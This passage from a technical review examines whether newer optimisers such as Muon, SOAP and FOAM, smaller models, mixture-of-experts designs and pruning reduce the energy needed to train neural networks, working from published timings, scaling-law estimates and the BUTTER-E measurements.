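2. Every ten steps or so, it finds the eigenvectors of both averages. These are the directions in which the gradients no longer vary together.
3. It rotates the gradient into those directions.
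4. It applies Adam's averaging and division there.
5. It rotates the result back and updates the parameters.

In the example, the rotated gradient has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adam's division turns both numbers into 1, and rotating back gives the same update as Muon. On later steps SOAP and Muon differ, because SOAP keeps a record of how large the gradients have been in each direction.

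SOAP stores six extra numbers per parameter for a square matrix, and its storage for the mix of matrices in a typical language model is about 4.5 times AdamW's. For the 7-billion-parameter example, that would be roughly 250 gigabytes instead of 56, more than three 80-gigabyte H100s could hold. SOAP must also find eigenvectors, which is slow, and the work grows with the cube of a layer's width.

*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (Yu, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOAM, a version of SOAP that uses fewer computing resources. FOAM rotates only the input side of each matrix, so it needs one set of eigenvectors instead of two. It also replaces the full grid of squared-gradient averages with one number per row and one per column. This halves SOAP's storage.

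### The break-even rule

To compare the energy an optimiser needs to reach a given loss with AdamW's, on the same hardware and with the same batch size:

**energy ratio = ratio of steps × ratio of time per step × ratio of power**

If a new optimiser draws the same power as the old one but takes k times as long per step, it uses the same total energy when it cuts the number of steps by a fraction 1 − 1/k.

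Yu and colleagues timed each optimiser on eight H100 GPUs. They trained models similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on about 20 tokens per parameter in batches of half a million tokens.

| Optimiser | Time per step, 124 million parameters | Steps it must save | Time per step, 760 million parameters | Steps it must save | Final loss, 760 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 311 ms | | 1,449 ms | | 2.847 |
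| Muon | 361 ms (+16%) | 14% | 1,668 ms (+15%) | 13% | 2.806 |
| FOAM | 393 ms (+26%) | 21% | 1,692 ms (+17%) | 14% | 2.796 |
| SOAP | 536 ms (+72%) | 42% | 3,343 ms (+131%) | 57% | 2.791 |

Muon should need less than 1% more arithmetic at the smaller size, yet its steps took 16% longer. Small matrix multiplications use a large GPU inefficiently, and the eight GPUs may each have repeated the same optimiser work instead of sharing it. Better software can probably reduce this overhead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers that put the overhead of matrix-based optimisers below 10% with a good implementation, which would lower the break-even point to a saving of about 9% of steps.

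Yu's team also report how long each optimiser took to reach AdamW's final loss. At 760 million parameters, AdamW took 10.55 hours, FOAM 10.53, Muon 11.12 and SOAP 22.66. On these figures, none of the newer optimisers saves meaningful time.

The comparison is unfair to AdamW's competitors, because they reached the target loss before their learning-rate schedules had finished. Muon reached it after 11.12 hours, at about step 24,000 of 29,550, when its learning rate was still nearly twice its final value. A Muon run planned to be shorter would have reached the same loss sooner. AdamW also reached it early, after 10.55 hours of an 11.9-hour run, presumably because its noisy validation loss touched the final average before the end. Kaddour's team found the opposite mistake, which put the baseline at a disadvantage.

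The final losses allow a rough correction. At 760 million parameters, Muon's loss is 0.041 lower than AdamW's. By the formula refitted to Hoffmann's data, AdamW would need about 1.35 times as much data to close that gap. Muon should therefore match AdamW with about 26% fewer steps, well above the 13% reduction it needs to break even. At equal power, it would use about 15% less energy. The same calculation gives a saving of about 20% for FOAM, while SOAP would use about 50% more energy than AdamW despite needing a third fewer steps. At 124 million parameters, Muon would save only about 6%, FOAM would roughly break even and SOAP would use 35% more. The formula comes from models trained on different text, so these percentages could easily be off by several points.

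The assumption of equal power is also a guess. Finding eigenvectors probably leaves much of the chip idle, in which case SOAP's extra time would draw less power than the rest of its training time. If SOAP's extra time at 760 million parameters drew as little power as Enskat and Wiesner's nearly idle A100, and the rest of its training time drew as much as their busy one, its break-even point would fall from 57% of steps to 45%. Including the power drawn by the rest of the server would raise it again.

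A shorter run can also use more energy if it needs more GPUs. Yu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter model with larger batches and estimated the training time if the number of GPUs grew in proportion. With two million tokens per batch instead of half a million, FOAM would match AdamW's original result in 8.2 minutes instead of 24.9. But it would need four times as many GPUs, so total GPU time, and probably energy, would be about a third higher than in AdamW's original run. AdamW could not use the larger batches, because its loss rose from 3.370 to 3.956.

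### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

In work first released in September 2025, Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models of up to 520 million parameters, they tuned unusually carefully, adjusting each optimiser's settings one at a time until the loss stopped improving. They also found that many earlier papers had used a poorly tuned AdamW as their baseline. Changing only AdamW's learning rate in a popular training recipe doubled the training speed of a 100-million-parameter model.

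Wen's team measured speedup in tokens, so a speedup of 1.4× means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. No optimiser did better than about 1.4× against well-tuned AdamW, and the best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all worked on whole matrices. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup of Muon and SOAP fell to about 1.1×, and NadamW, which needs almost no extra arithmetic, did just as well. The 1.2-billion-parameter model averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks when trained with Muon and 67.2% when trained with AdamW. Extrapolating from 16 runs, the team predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

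Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a steady speedup of about 1.4× for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It attributed the decline in other studies to badly scaled settings. Developers usually tune a small model and then adjust its settings for a larger one, and the right adjustment depends on the optimiser. As layers get wider, AdamW's learning rate should fall in proportion to the number of inputs. Muon's depends on the ratio of outputs to inputs, so it stays the same when both double. When Qiu's team scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay by rules that work for AdamW, Muon's speedup at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×.

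Such sensitivity is plausible because the differences in loss are tiny. Under the refitted formula, a 1.4× speedup lowers the final loss by only 0.039 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 24 billion tokens, and a 1.1× speedup lowers it by 0.011. Wen's team accepted losses within 0.0064 of the best when deciding which settings to stop tuning at larger sizes, and that margin is more than half the effect of a 1.1× speedup. They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, but for AdamW, not Muon.

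More support for this explanation comes from the lead author of the study that found the decline. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, propose Hyperball, a small addition to an existing optimiser that replaces weight decay. In many current models, normalisation steps largely cancel the overall size of a weight matrix, so mainly its direction matters. An update of a given size turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay affects learning mostly by controlling the size of the matrix, which makes its best setting hard to predict. Hyperball instead keeps the size fixed:

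**W ← R × unit(W − ηR × unit(u))**

Here u is the update computed by Muon or Adam, unit(X) scales X so that its squared entries add up to 1, and R is the size of W at the start of training. The learning rate η directly sets how far each step turns W. The rescaling takes only a few operations per parameter. The best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across model widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for the usual versions of AdamW and Muon.

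At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW, measured by tokens used, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion parameters, it finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this is weaker evidence because the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, described the differences by adding two factors to Hoffmann's formula:

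**L = E + A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β**

AdamW has ρ_N = ρ_D = 1. With an optimiser whose ρ_D is 2, a model learns as much from each token as it would from two with AdamW. In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, Muon's ρ_D was 2.08 for one design and dataset and 1.41 for another, while SOAP's was 2.57 and 1.75. These factors can't settle the dispute, because the formula assumes each one is the same at every model size. But Volkova's team also found that fitting a separate formula for each optimiser is unreliable, since very different constants fit the same runs almost equally well. Wen's prediction for 7 billion parameters relied on separate fits for AdamW and Muon, so it deserves little weight.

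In the longest runs, Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, of which 8 billion were active for each token, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently reached lower losses than AdamW. For the largest model, Muon finished with a lower loss than AdamW even though its batches were twice as large. The Muon-trained model averaged 63.5% on coding tests, compared with 59.0% for AdamW, but 80.8% on mathematics, compared with 84.0%.

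These runs make it unlikely that the advantage disappears at large scale, but they don't show how big it is. Khona's team matched the size of the updates across optimisers instead of tuning each one separately, and reported neither the speedup in tokens nor the time per step. Their batches of 25 million tokens or more may also have put AdamW at a disadvantage. Refreshing SOAP's eigenvectors only every ten steps, from out-of-date gradients, made large-batch training unstable and ruined a run of an 8-billion-parameter model. The team fixed this by refreshing them at every step with the current gradient included, which requires more computation.

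The table converts Muon's speedups into energy, assuming equal power and steps that take either 15% longer, as Yu's team measured, or 5% longer, which good software might achieve.

| Study | Largest model | Muon's speedup in tokens | Energy if steps take 15% longer | Energy if steps take 5% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, ordinary Muon | 1.2 billion | 1.1× | +5% | −5% |
| Wen and colleagues, with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2× to 1.3× | −4% to −12% | −12% to −19% |
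| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 1.4× | −18% | −25% |
| Volkova and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 1.41× to 2.08× | −18% to −45% | −26% to −50% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. When Volkova's team measured running time instead of tokens for the first of their two designs, SOAP's factor fell from 2.57 to 1.44 and Muon's from 2.08 to 1.01, although Muon's model-size factor rose to 1.22. A factor of 1.44 would still make SOAP faster than AdamW, but SOAP appears slower in Yu's timings. Volkova's team warn that results in seconds depend heavily on the software and hardware.

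Neither these teams nor Yu and colleagues report joules among their main results. Volkova's team mention kilowatt-hours as a possible measure of compute, but they recorded time in seconds. Every energy figure here is therefore inferred from tokens or running time.

Differences in tuning seem the most likely reason Wen's first study and Qiu's disagree. Batch size doesn't explain it, because larger batches favour Muon, yet Wen's team used batches at least three times as large as Qiu's and found the smaller speedup. To settle the matter, someone would have to tune the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser at several model sizes, including some well above 1.5 billion parameters, and train each model for several different lengths. Logging the GPUs' energy use during those runs would add almost nothing to the cost.

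### Early leads that disappear

An optimiser that lowers the loss quickly at first may still finish behind, because reducing the learning rate helps some runs more than others. Suppose two runs have losses of 2.90 and 2.92 before the learning rate falls, and 0.02 of the first loss and 0.06 of the second come from the parameters jumping around good values. If the lower learning rate removes that part of the loss and nothing else changes, the runs finish at 2.88 and 2.86, so the second run overtakes the first.

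Loss curves do cross in this way in real runs. In Wen's first study, the curves of different optimisers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell, and changing only the weight decay could make the loss fall faster early on but level off at a higher value. Hyperball starts slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtakes it late in the run. Khona's team tested a version of Muon that splits one of the attention matrices into three before orthogonalising. It had a lower loss early on, but the advantage had gone by one trillion tokens.

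The best optimiser also depends on the planned length of the run, even when researchers compare only finished models. Wen and colleagues found Muon best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and the related optimiser Kron overtook it at about 160. At 320, SOAP beat Muon on models of 130 and 300 million parameters, and NadamW also beat it on the smaller model. Developers often train for longer still. Olmo 3 7B, for example, was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter. Developers who rely on tests at the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 may therefore choose the wrong optimiser for such a model.

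### A possible cost after fine-tuning

Many developers fine-tune a language model after its main training, or pretraining, and the model with the lower pretraining loss may not be the better starting point. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with Muon and AdamW, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, harder mathematics, instructions and music. They measured how well each model learned the new task and used its loss on text like the pretraining data to measure how much it forgot. A higher fine-tuning learning rate generally improves learning but increases forgetting, so they tried many rates and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each model could reach. The study included almost 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

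Muon had a lower pretraining loss than AdamW every time. With little pretraining data, it also gave the better model after fine-tuning, but with enough data AdamW gave the better one. On the harder mathematics, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter model. For the 600-million-parameter model, it did so at only 10 tokens per parameter, below the usual compute-optimal amount. The crossover point varied between tasks, but on all of them it came earlier for larger models.

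Li's team fine-tuned the Muon models with both optimisers, so a mismatch between the optimisers used for pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't explain the result. They suggest that Muon's models become relatively fragile. For each prediction, they subtracted the average score of the wrong tokens from the score of the correct one, then divided the difference by the spread of the wrong scores. A small ratio means a modest change to the scores can push a wrong token into first place. With more pretraining data, this ratio shifted in AdamW's favour. They also proved that a similar shift happens in a very simple memory model, but the proof covers a single update and compares Muon with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

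The largest model tested had 600 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the effect matters for models with 7 billion or more. If it does, a developer who pretrains with Muon to save 15% of the energy could end up with a worse model after fine-tuning. Energy to target would then have to include fine-tuning, with the target set for the fine-tuned model.

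## Does a smaller model take less energy to train?

A smaller model usually takes less energy per training example, because the computer performs fewer operations on each one. But it learns less from each example, so it needs more of them to reach a given loss. A model with half the parameters can therefore use half the energy per example and still use more energy in total to reach the same loss.

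### Shrinking a network without training it for longer

Many comparisons of large and small networks train both for the same number of epochs, so they measure only the energy per example. In *Uncovering Energy-Efficient Practices in Deep Learning Training*, Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023) trained simple image classifiers, some with four convolutional layers and some with one, for 25 epochs each on an older consumer GPU.

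| | Four layers | One layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, GPU energy | 1,674 J | 857 J | −49% |
| Fashion-MNIST, best accuracy | 88.9% | 88.7% | −0.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, GPU energy | 4,588 J | 2,758 J | −40% |
| CIFAR-10, best accuracy | 72.5% | 60.9% | −11.6 points |

On the pictures of clothing, the extra layers nearly doubled the energy used but barely improved the results. On the harder photographs, the smaller network did far worse, and the experiment doesn't show whether more training would have helped it match the larger one. The team subtracted the energy the GPU uses when idle, so the percentage saving for the whole computer would probably be smaller.

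The networks with one convolutional layer may not have had fewer parameters. Each convolutional layer was followed by a step that shrinks the image, so removing three layers and their shrinking steps leaves much larger inputs to the fully connected layers at the end, which then need more parameters. Energy use fell because the networks did less computation per image.

### How much more data a smaller language model needs

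For language models, the loss formula gives an estimate of the energy to target. Solving it for the number of tokens gives

**D = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)**

where L is now the target loss. With the refitted constants, the 7-billion-parameter example trained on 140 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.17, of which 0.18 comes from the model's limited size and 0.17 from the limited data. Halving the model raises the first number to 0.23, so the second has to fall to 0.13 to keep the total the same. That takes about 2.5 times as many tokens. Since each token needs only half the operations, the total compute rises by 24%.

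The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The energy column assumes 40% utilisation throughout.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to the example | Energy, chips only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 billion | 56 billion | 2 | 1.60 | 4.6 MWh |
| 14 billion | 81 billion | 6 | 1.15 | 3.3 MWh |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 1.00 | 2.9 MWh |
| 3.5 billion | 348 billion | 100 | 1.24 | 3.6 MWh |
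| 1.75 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1,350 | 4.2 | 12.2 MWh |
| 1 billion | no amount is enough | | | |

The 7-billion-parameter model is close to compute-optimal for this loss, so training a smaller or larger model to the same loss takes more energy. The increase is modest for small changes in size but grows quickly as the model shrinks. A quarter-size model needs about 17 times the tokens and 4 times the compute, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters needs roughly 47 trillion tokens. The target loss is 0.36 above the irreducible loss of 1.82. At about 1 billion parameters, the model's limited size alone adds that much, so it cannot reach the target however many tokens it is trained on.

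A smaller model saves training energy if the original was too large for its data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026). That is 1.7 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula predicts that a model with about 41 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens, would have reached the same loss with 39% less compute. The formula was fitted to models much smaller than GPT-3, so the percentage is rough, but in practice Chinchilla did outperform much larger models.

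### How reliable are these estimates?

The estimates get less reliable as the model shrinks, because they depend on a small difference between larger numbers. If the formula's prediction of the quarter-size model's loss is off by 1%, that model could need from 7 to 55 times as many tokens as the original. For the half-size model, the same error gives a range of 1.6 to 4.2 times as many tokens, so training could take from 20% less compute than the original to about twice as much.

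Errors of that size are realistic. *Skaling* found that the formula is least accurate where model size and data are most out of balance, with errors of several per cent. In one test, which used lower-compute training runs to predict higher-compute ones, the formula's loss predictions were off by 1.9% on average for runs with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter. On the original Chinchilla measurements, however, the standard formula was about as accurate as the paper's alternative.

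The most direct evidence on small models trained on a great deal of data comes from Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the smallest model was trained at the 10,000 ratio, and its loss was still falling. They therefore found no evidence for an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size can never catch up.

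That result doesn't rule out a minimum size. In the refitted formula, adding data could still remove 0.07 of the loss of a 150-million-parameter model at 10,000 tokens per parameter, so the loss should still be falling there. But it falls towards a limit, and no amount of data can bring it below that. By the formula, the minimum size for the 7-billion-parameter example is about 14% of the original, but no one has trained a model long enough to check.

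Sardana's team also found that formulas fitted only to runs with ordinary amounts of data overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. The penalty for shrinking a model may therefore be larger than the table suggests. With the constants they fitted to all 47 runs, the half-size model would need roughly 3.5 times the tokens and 70% more compute. They used different text and a different model design, so these figures can't replace those in the table.

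These are estimates of compute, and *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that energy also depends on how efficiently the chips share the work. A smaller model may fit on fewer GPUs and use less energy for communication between them, or it may run each GPU less efficiently. Either effect could outweigh a 24% difference in compute.

### BUTTER-E: measured energy for 40,000 small networks

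The largest set of direct measurements covers much smaller networks. *Measuring the Energy Consumption and Efficiency of Deep Neural Networks* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2024) introduced BUTTER-E, a dataset of training runs at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The networks were all fully connected and came in eight shapes, with 2 to 20 layers and 32 to about 34 million parameters. They were trained on 13 fairly simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. Every run used batches of 256 examples and the same learning rate.

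Each run had a node to itself, a node being one computer in the laboratory's cluster. Some nodes had only CPUs, and others also had two V100 GPUs. A management chip recorded the whole node's power once a minute.

The 2024 paper reports 63,527 runs in its summary but 41,129 in its main text. A version that Tripp and colleagues published as a technical report in 2026 also gives 41,129. From these, the team discarded 665 runs with missing or zero power readings and 241 that had taken implausibly long, leaving 40,223 usable runs.

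On GPU nodes, the energy per example hardly changed with network size up to about a million parameters, so a network with a thousand parameters used about as much as one with several hundred thousand. Above a million, the energy rose roughly in proportion to size. On CPU nodes, it rose slowly up to around a million parameters and then roughly in proportion to size. The median was 9.5 millijoules per example on GPU nodes and 6.2 on CPU nodes, so for many of these networks the GPUs wasted energy.

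Deeper networks also used more energy. On CPUs, the median was 3.0 millijoules per example for networks with two layers and 9.9 for those with 20. A computer has to finish one layer before it can start the next, and each layer adds some fixed work.

Tripp's team found the energy needed to reach a target loss by combining these measurements with an earlier dataset that recorded the loss of similar networks after every epoch. Larger networks needed slightly fewer epochs to reach any given loss. The network that needed the fewest operations was usually only a little larger than the smallest one that could reach the target, but the one that used the least measured energy was often much larger. On a GPU, enlarging a network with well below a million parameters added almost no energy per example and reduced the number of examples needed.

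In a smaller study of convolutional networks, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2024) also found that training efficiency doesn't change in proportion to model size. They warn that training a network for longer than it needs can distort efficiency comparisons.

### Do caches explain the result?

Tripp and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to caches. A cache is a small, fast memory on the processor chip that keeps copies of recently used data. Reading data from the cache takes less time and energy than reading it from main memory. Processors usually have several levels of cache, each larger and slower than the one before. The V100's largest, the level-2 cache, holds 6 mebibytes (about 6.3 million bytes).

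A program's working set is the data it uses repeatedly during one part of its work. In the forward pass, this is mainly the network's parameters. At 4 bytes each, about 1.6 million of them fit in the V100's level-2 cache. The backward pass also needs a gradient for every parameter, so its working set outgrows the cache at half that many parameters or fewer. When the working set doesn't fit, the chip has to fetch some of the data from main memory again for every batch.

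The network that used the least energy to reach the target was almost always within a factor of two of the size at which one of these working sets no longer fit in a cache. The team therefore recommends choosing a network whose working set just fills a cache or slightly exceeds it.

This test is fairly loose. The tested sizes were a factor of two apart, and a match could involve any of several working sets and cache levels, so a good share of the sizes would count as close to a boundary.

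A high fixed energy cost per step would produce much the same pattern without any cache effect. Suppose each step uses a fixed energy F plus an amount c for each of the N parameters, and the number of steps needed to reach the target is proportional to N^(−p). The energy to target is then proportional to

**N^(−p) × (F + cN)**

and is lowest at

**N = p/(1 − p) × F/c**

If a network ten times as large needs about 20% fewer steps, p is about 0.1 and the most energy-efficient size is one ninth of F/c. Up to that size, enlarging the network saves energy because it reduces the number of steps, and most of the energy used in each step is the fixed amount F. If F were zero, the smallest network to which the rule applies would use the least energy.

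Fixed energy use in BUTTER-E was very high. An idle GPU node drew 374 or 403 watts, and the reported energy includes this idle power. At 9.5 millijoules per example, a batch of 256 uses 2.4 joules, which an idle node would use in 6.5 milliseconds. A V100 running at full speed could do the arithmetic for a million-parameter network on that batch in about 0.1 milliseconds. Most of the energy therefore seems to have gone to keeping the node on while the software prepared many small operations for the GPU.

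The same kind of estimate makes it doubtful that outgrowing the cache could by itself visibly raise the GPUs' energy use. A million parameters occupy about 4 million bytes, which the V100 can read from its main memory in roughly 0.004 milliseconds. Even fetching ten times that much data per step would add a delay of less than 1% of 6.5 milliseconds.

Communication between the two GPUs might explain more of it. Each GPU held its own copy of the network, so they had to combine their gradients after every batch. For the largest networks, exchanging the roughly 134 million bytes of gradients would take around 10 milliseconds over an ordinary connection between graphics cards. Tripp's team didn't time this exchange separately, so this explanation is untested.

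They acknowledge the role of fixed energy use. Their energy model, which includes caches and overheads, matched the GPU runs to within 2.7% on average but the CPU runs only to within 20%. They think the GPU runs were easier to predict because the GPU nodes used more power regardless of the network. The units of the model's individual energy values need checking before anyone reuses them. The model lists a fixed 3,080 joules for each pass through the network on a GPU node. Even with one batch per epoch, 3,000 epochs would then take more energy than any run in the dataset.

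Batch size matters because the examples in a batch share the fixed energy of each step. With 2,560 examples per batch instead of 256, the fixed energy per example would fall by about 90%, and differences between networks would probably appear at much smaller network sizes. Testing several batch sizes, with and without a second GPU, would show how much of the pattern comes from caches.

Under either explanation, shrinking a network that already leaves the GPU mostly idle saves little energy, and a slightly larger network may reach the target with less. Using larger batches, training several networks on the GPU at once, or moving the job to a CPU may save more.

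The recommendation to match a network to a cache doesn't apply to large language models. In a 16-bit format, 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes, more than 2,000 times the size of the V100's level-2 cache. A model half that size would still be far too large to fit.

### Why developers train small models for so long

The training energy needed to reach a given loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, but most developers now use far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,900 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives token counts for two other models in the table.

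| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.46 trillion | 350 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

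The reason is inference. A smaller model uses less energy for every token it processes after training, and a popular model may process trillions. The extra training compute is a one-off cost. Let the larger model have N₀ parameters and D₀ training tokens, and let the smaller one, with the same loss, have N₁ and D₁. Since a training token takes three times as many operations as an inference token, the smaller model has the lower total compute after

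**tokens served = 3 × (N₁D₁ − N₀D₀) / (N₀ − N₁)**

For the 7-billion-parameter example and its half-size replacement, this gives about 205 billion tokens, or 400 million answers of 512 tokens. A widely used chatbot will generate that many, but a model used only for a few experiments won't. The quarter-size model uses less total energy than the original after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but it doesn't use less than the half-size model until about 5 trillion.

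Sardana and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Using Hoffmann's original constants, they calculated that training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data would reduce total compute by 17%. With the refitted constants and 20 tokens per parameter for the larger model, the saving is about 28%.

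An operation often uses more energy in inference than in training, but these calculations treat the two as equal. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip may spend most of its time fetching parameters from memory. Sardana's team cites utilisation as low as 1% for generating text, compared with 40% to 60% in training. If an inference operation took ten times as much energy as a training operation, the half-size model would break even after only about 20 billion tokens. Serving many users at once raises utilisation, so the true break-even point depends heavily on how the developer runs the model.

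In one of their examples, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that serves 2 trillion tokens needs only 1.3% more total operations than the best alternative of equal quality. But it costs 36% more than the cheapest alternative once the calculation includes low utilisation and hardware prices. The 36% is a difference in money rather than energy, but low utilisation raises both.

Halving the parameters also doesn't necessarily halve the inference energy. *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025) measured GPU energy per request for the Pythia models and found that it rose almost linearly with size, except that the 410-million-parameter model used about as much as the 1-billion-parameter one. A likely reason, cited in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), is that the smaller model has 24 layers and the larger one only 16. As in BUTTER-E,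 more layers mean more steps that the chip has to run one after another. In the 2026 study's own tests, a 3.8-billion-parameter model used significantly more energy than two models with about 3 billion, a bigger gap than their sizes would suggest.

Llama 3 8B shows how much training compute developers will spend on a small model. By the refitted formula, a model with about 34 billion parameters, trained on about 640 billion tokens, would have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. If operations in training and inference use equal energy, the smaller model's lower inference energy offsets its extra training energy only after it has served about 11 trillion tokens. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data used to fit the formula, and Sardana's results suggest that the formula predicts too low a loss for the 8-billion-parameter model. Developers may still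 accept a higher energy bill because a small model answers faster and fits on cheaper hardware.

The case for small models is stronger when the model tries each question several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed the compute for training and inference and asked which model would be most likely to answer correctly at least once. Smaller models can make proportionally more attempts with the same inference compute, so a 7-billion-parameter model can make ten with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. By their method, the best models were much smaller than Hoffmann's and trained on much more data.

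They fitted their formulas to 106 models with at most 901 million parameters and then extrapolated to far larger training runs. They also trained some small models in the recommended range, which did better than the compute-optimal ones for the same inference budget. As in Amer's tests of unfinished models, the benefit is smaller for users who can't tell which attempt is right.

### Mixture-of-experts models

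In a dense model, reducing the operations per token requires removing parameters. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this by using only some of its parameters for each token. Each layer of a standard language model contains a fully connected block that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this block with many separate blocks, called experts, and a small gating network that selects a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes all the experts, but the N in the 6ND formula counts only the active parameters, which are those in the selected experts and in the parts of the network that every token passes through.

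Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured how much training compute mixture-of-experts models save compared with dense models. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. After training more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, they found that leverage increases as the share of active experts falls and as the compute budget grows. Expert size had a smaller effect, and an intermediate size gave the best results.

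To check their predictions, they trained two models on the same 1 trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a range of tests, using less than a seventh of the compute. An earlier mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeekMoE, had a smaller advantage. With 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters active, it performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, which is 2.5 times its active count.

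The sevenfold saving depends partly on the choice of baseline. The dense model processed 164 tokens per parameter, well past the compute-optimal ratio. According to the refitted formula, a dense model with about 14 billion parameters and 290 billion tokens would reach the same loss with a third less compute, which would reduce the saving to about fivefold. But the mixture-of-experts model was even further past its own optimum, at nearly 1,200 tokens per active parameter. Comparing the best possible run of each type could therefore give a saving larger or smaller than sevenfold.

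Tian and colleagues counted operations, not energy, and the energy saving is probably smaller than the compute saving. Utilisation falls because tokens have to travel between GPUs to reach their experts, some experts receive more work than others, and each expert's matrix multiplications are small. The Beam model, for example, reached only about half the utilisation of the dense Llama 3, although the two ran on different chips. By Enskat and Wiesner's figures for the A100, halving utilisation from 28% to 14% would turn a sevenfold saving in compute into a roughly 4.5-fold saving in energy, which is still much more than any optimiser has achieved.

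Memory limits the saving too, because the GPUs have to store every expert, including those a given token doesn't use. AdamW's two running averages for 17.5 billion parameters take about 140 gigabytes at 4 bytes per number, compared with 49 gigabytes for the dense model. Training may therefore need more GPUs, which use energy even while they wait for data. After training, the model still needs nearly three times as much memory as the dense one, although it performs only about a seventh of the operations for each token.

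## Do pruning, low-rank training and distillation make training cheaper?

A mixture-of-experts model uses less compute from the first training step. Pruning, low-rank methods and distillation aim for a network that needs less storage or compute to run, but many of them start from a trained full-size network. Compressing that network adds to the training energy and saves energy only at inference. To save training energy, a method has to reduce computation during training in a way the chip can exploit, without adding too many steps.

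### Pruning and sparse training

Pruning sets a network's least useful parameters to zero. Usually a developer trains the network, removes the parameters with the smallest absolute values, and trains it a little longer to recover lost accuracy. This method saves none of the energy used in the original training.

In 2019, Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis suggested that much of a network's training might be avoidable. They trained small image classifiers, pruned them, reset the remaining parameters to their starting values, and trained again. Networks with less than 10–20% of the original parameters could match the original accuracy in a similar number of training steps. But finding out which parameters to keep required training the network first, usually several times. If each round removes 20% of the remaining parameters, 21% are left after seven rounds, so it takes seven full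 training runs to find the smaller network before training it.

Dynamic sparse training avoids this by starting with most parameters at zero and changing which ones are active during training. One method, RigL, periodically switches off the active parameters with the smallest magnitudes and switches on the same number of inactive ones with the largest gradients. If the hardware skips the zeros, a fully connected network with 80% zeros needs about a fifth of the operations per example, so it could train on up to five times as many examples before the saving disappeared.

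GPUs seldom skip the zeros that pruning creates. They are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a zero in a block takes as much time as any other number. A program can store only the nonzero values, but then it also has to store their positions and fetch scattered data from memory, which is often slower than the full multiplication unless nearly all the values are zero.

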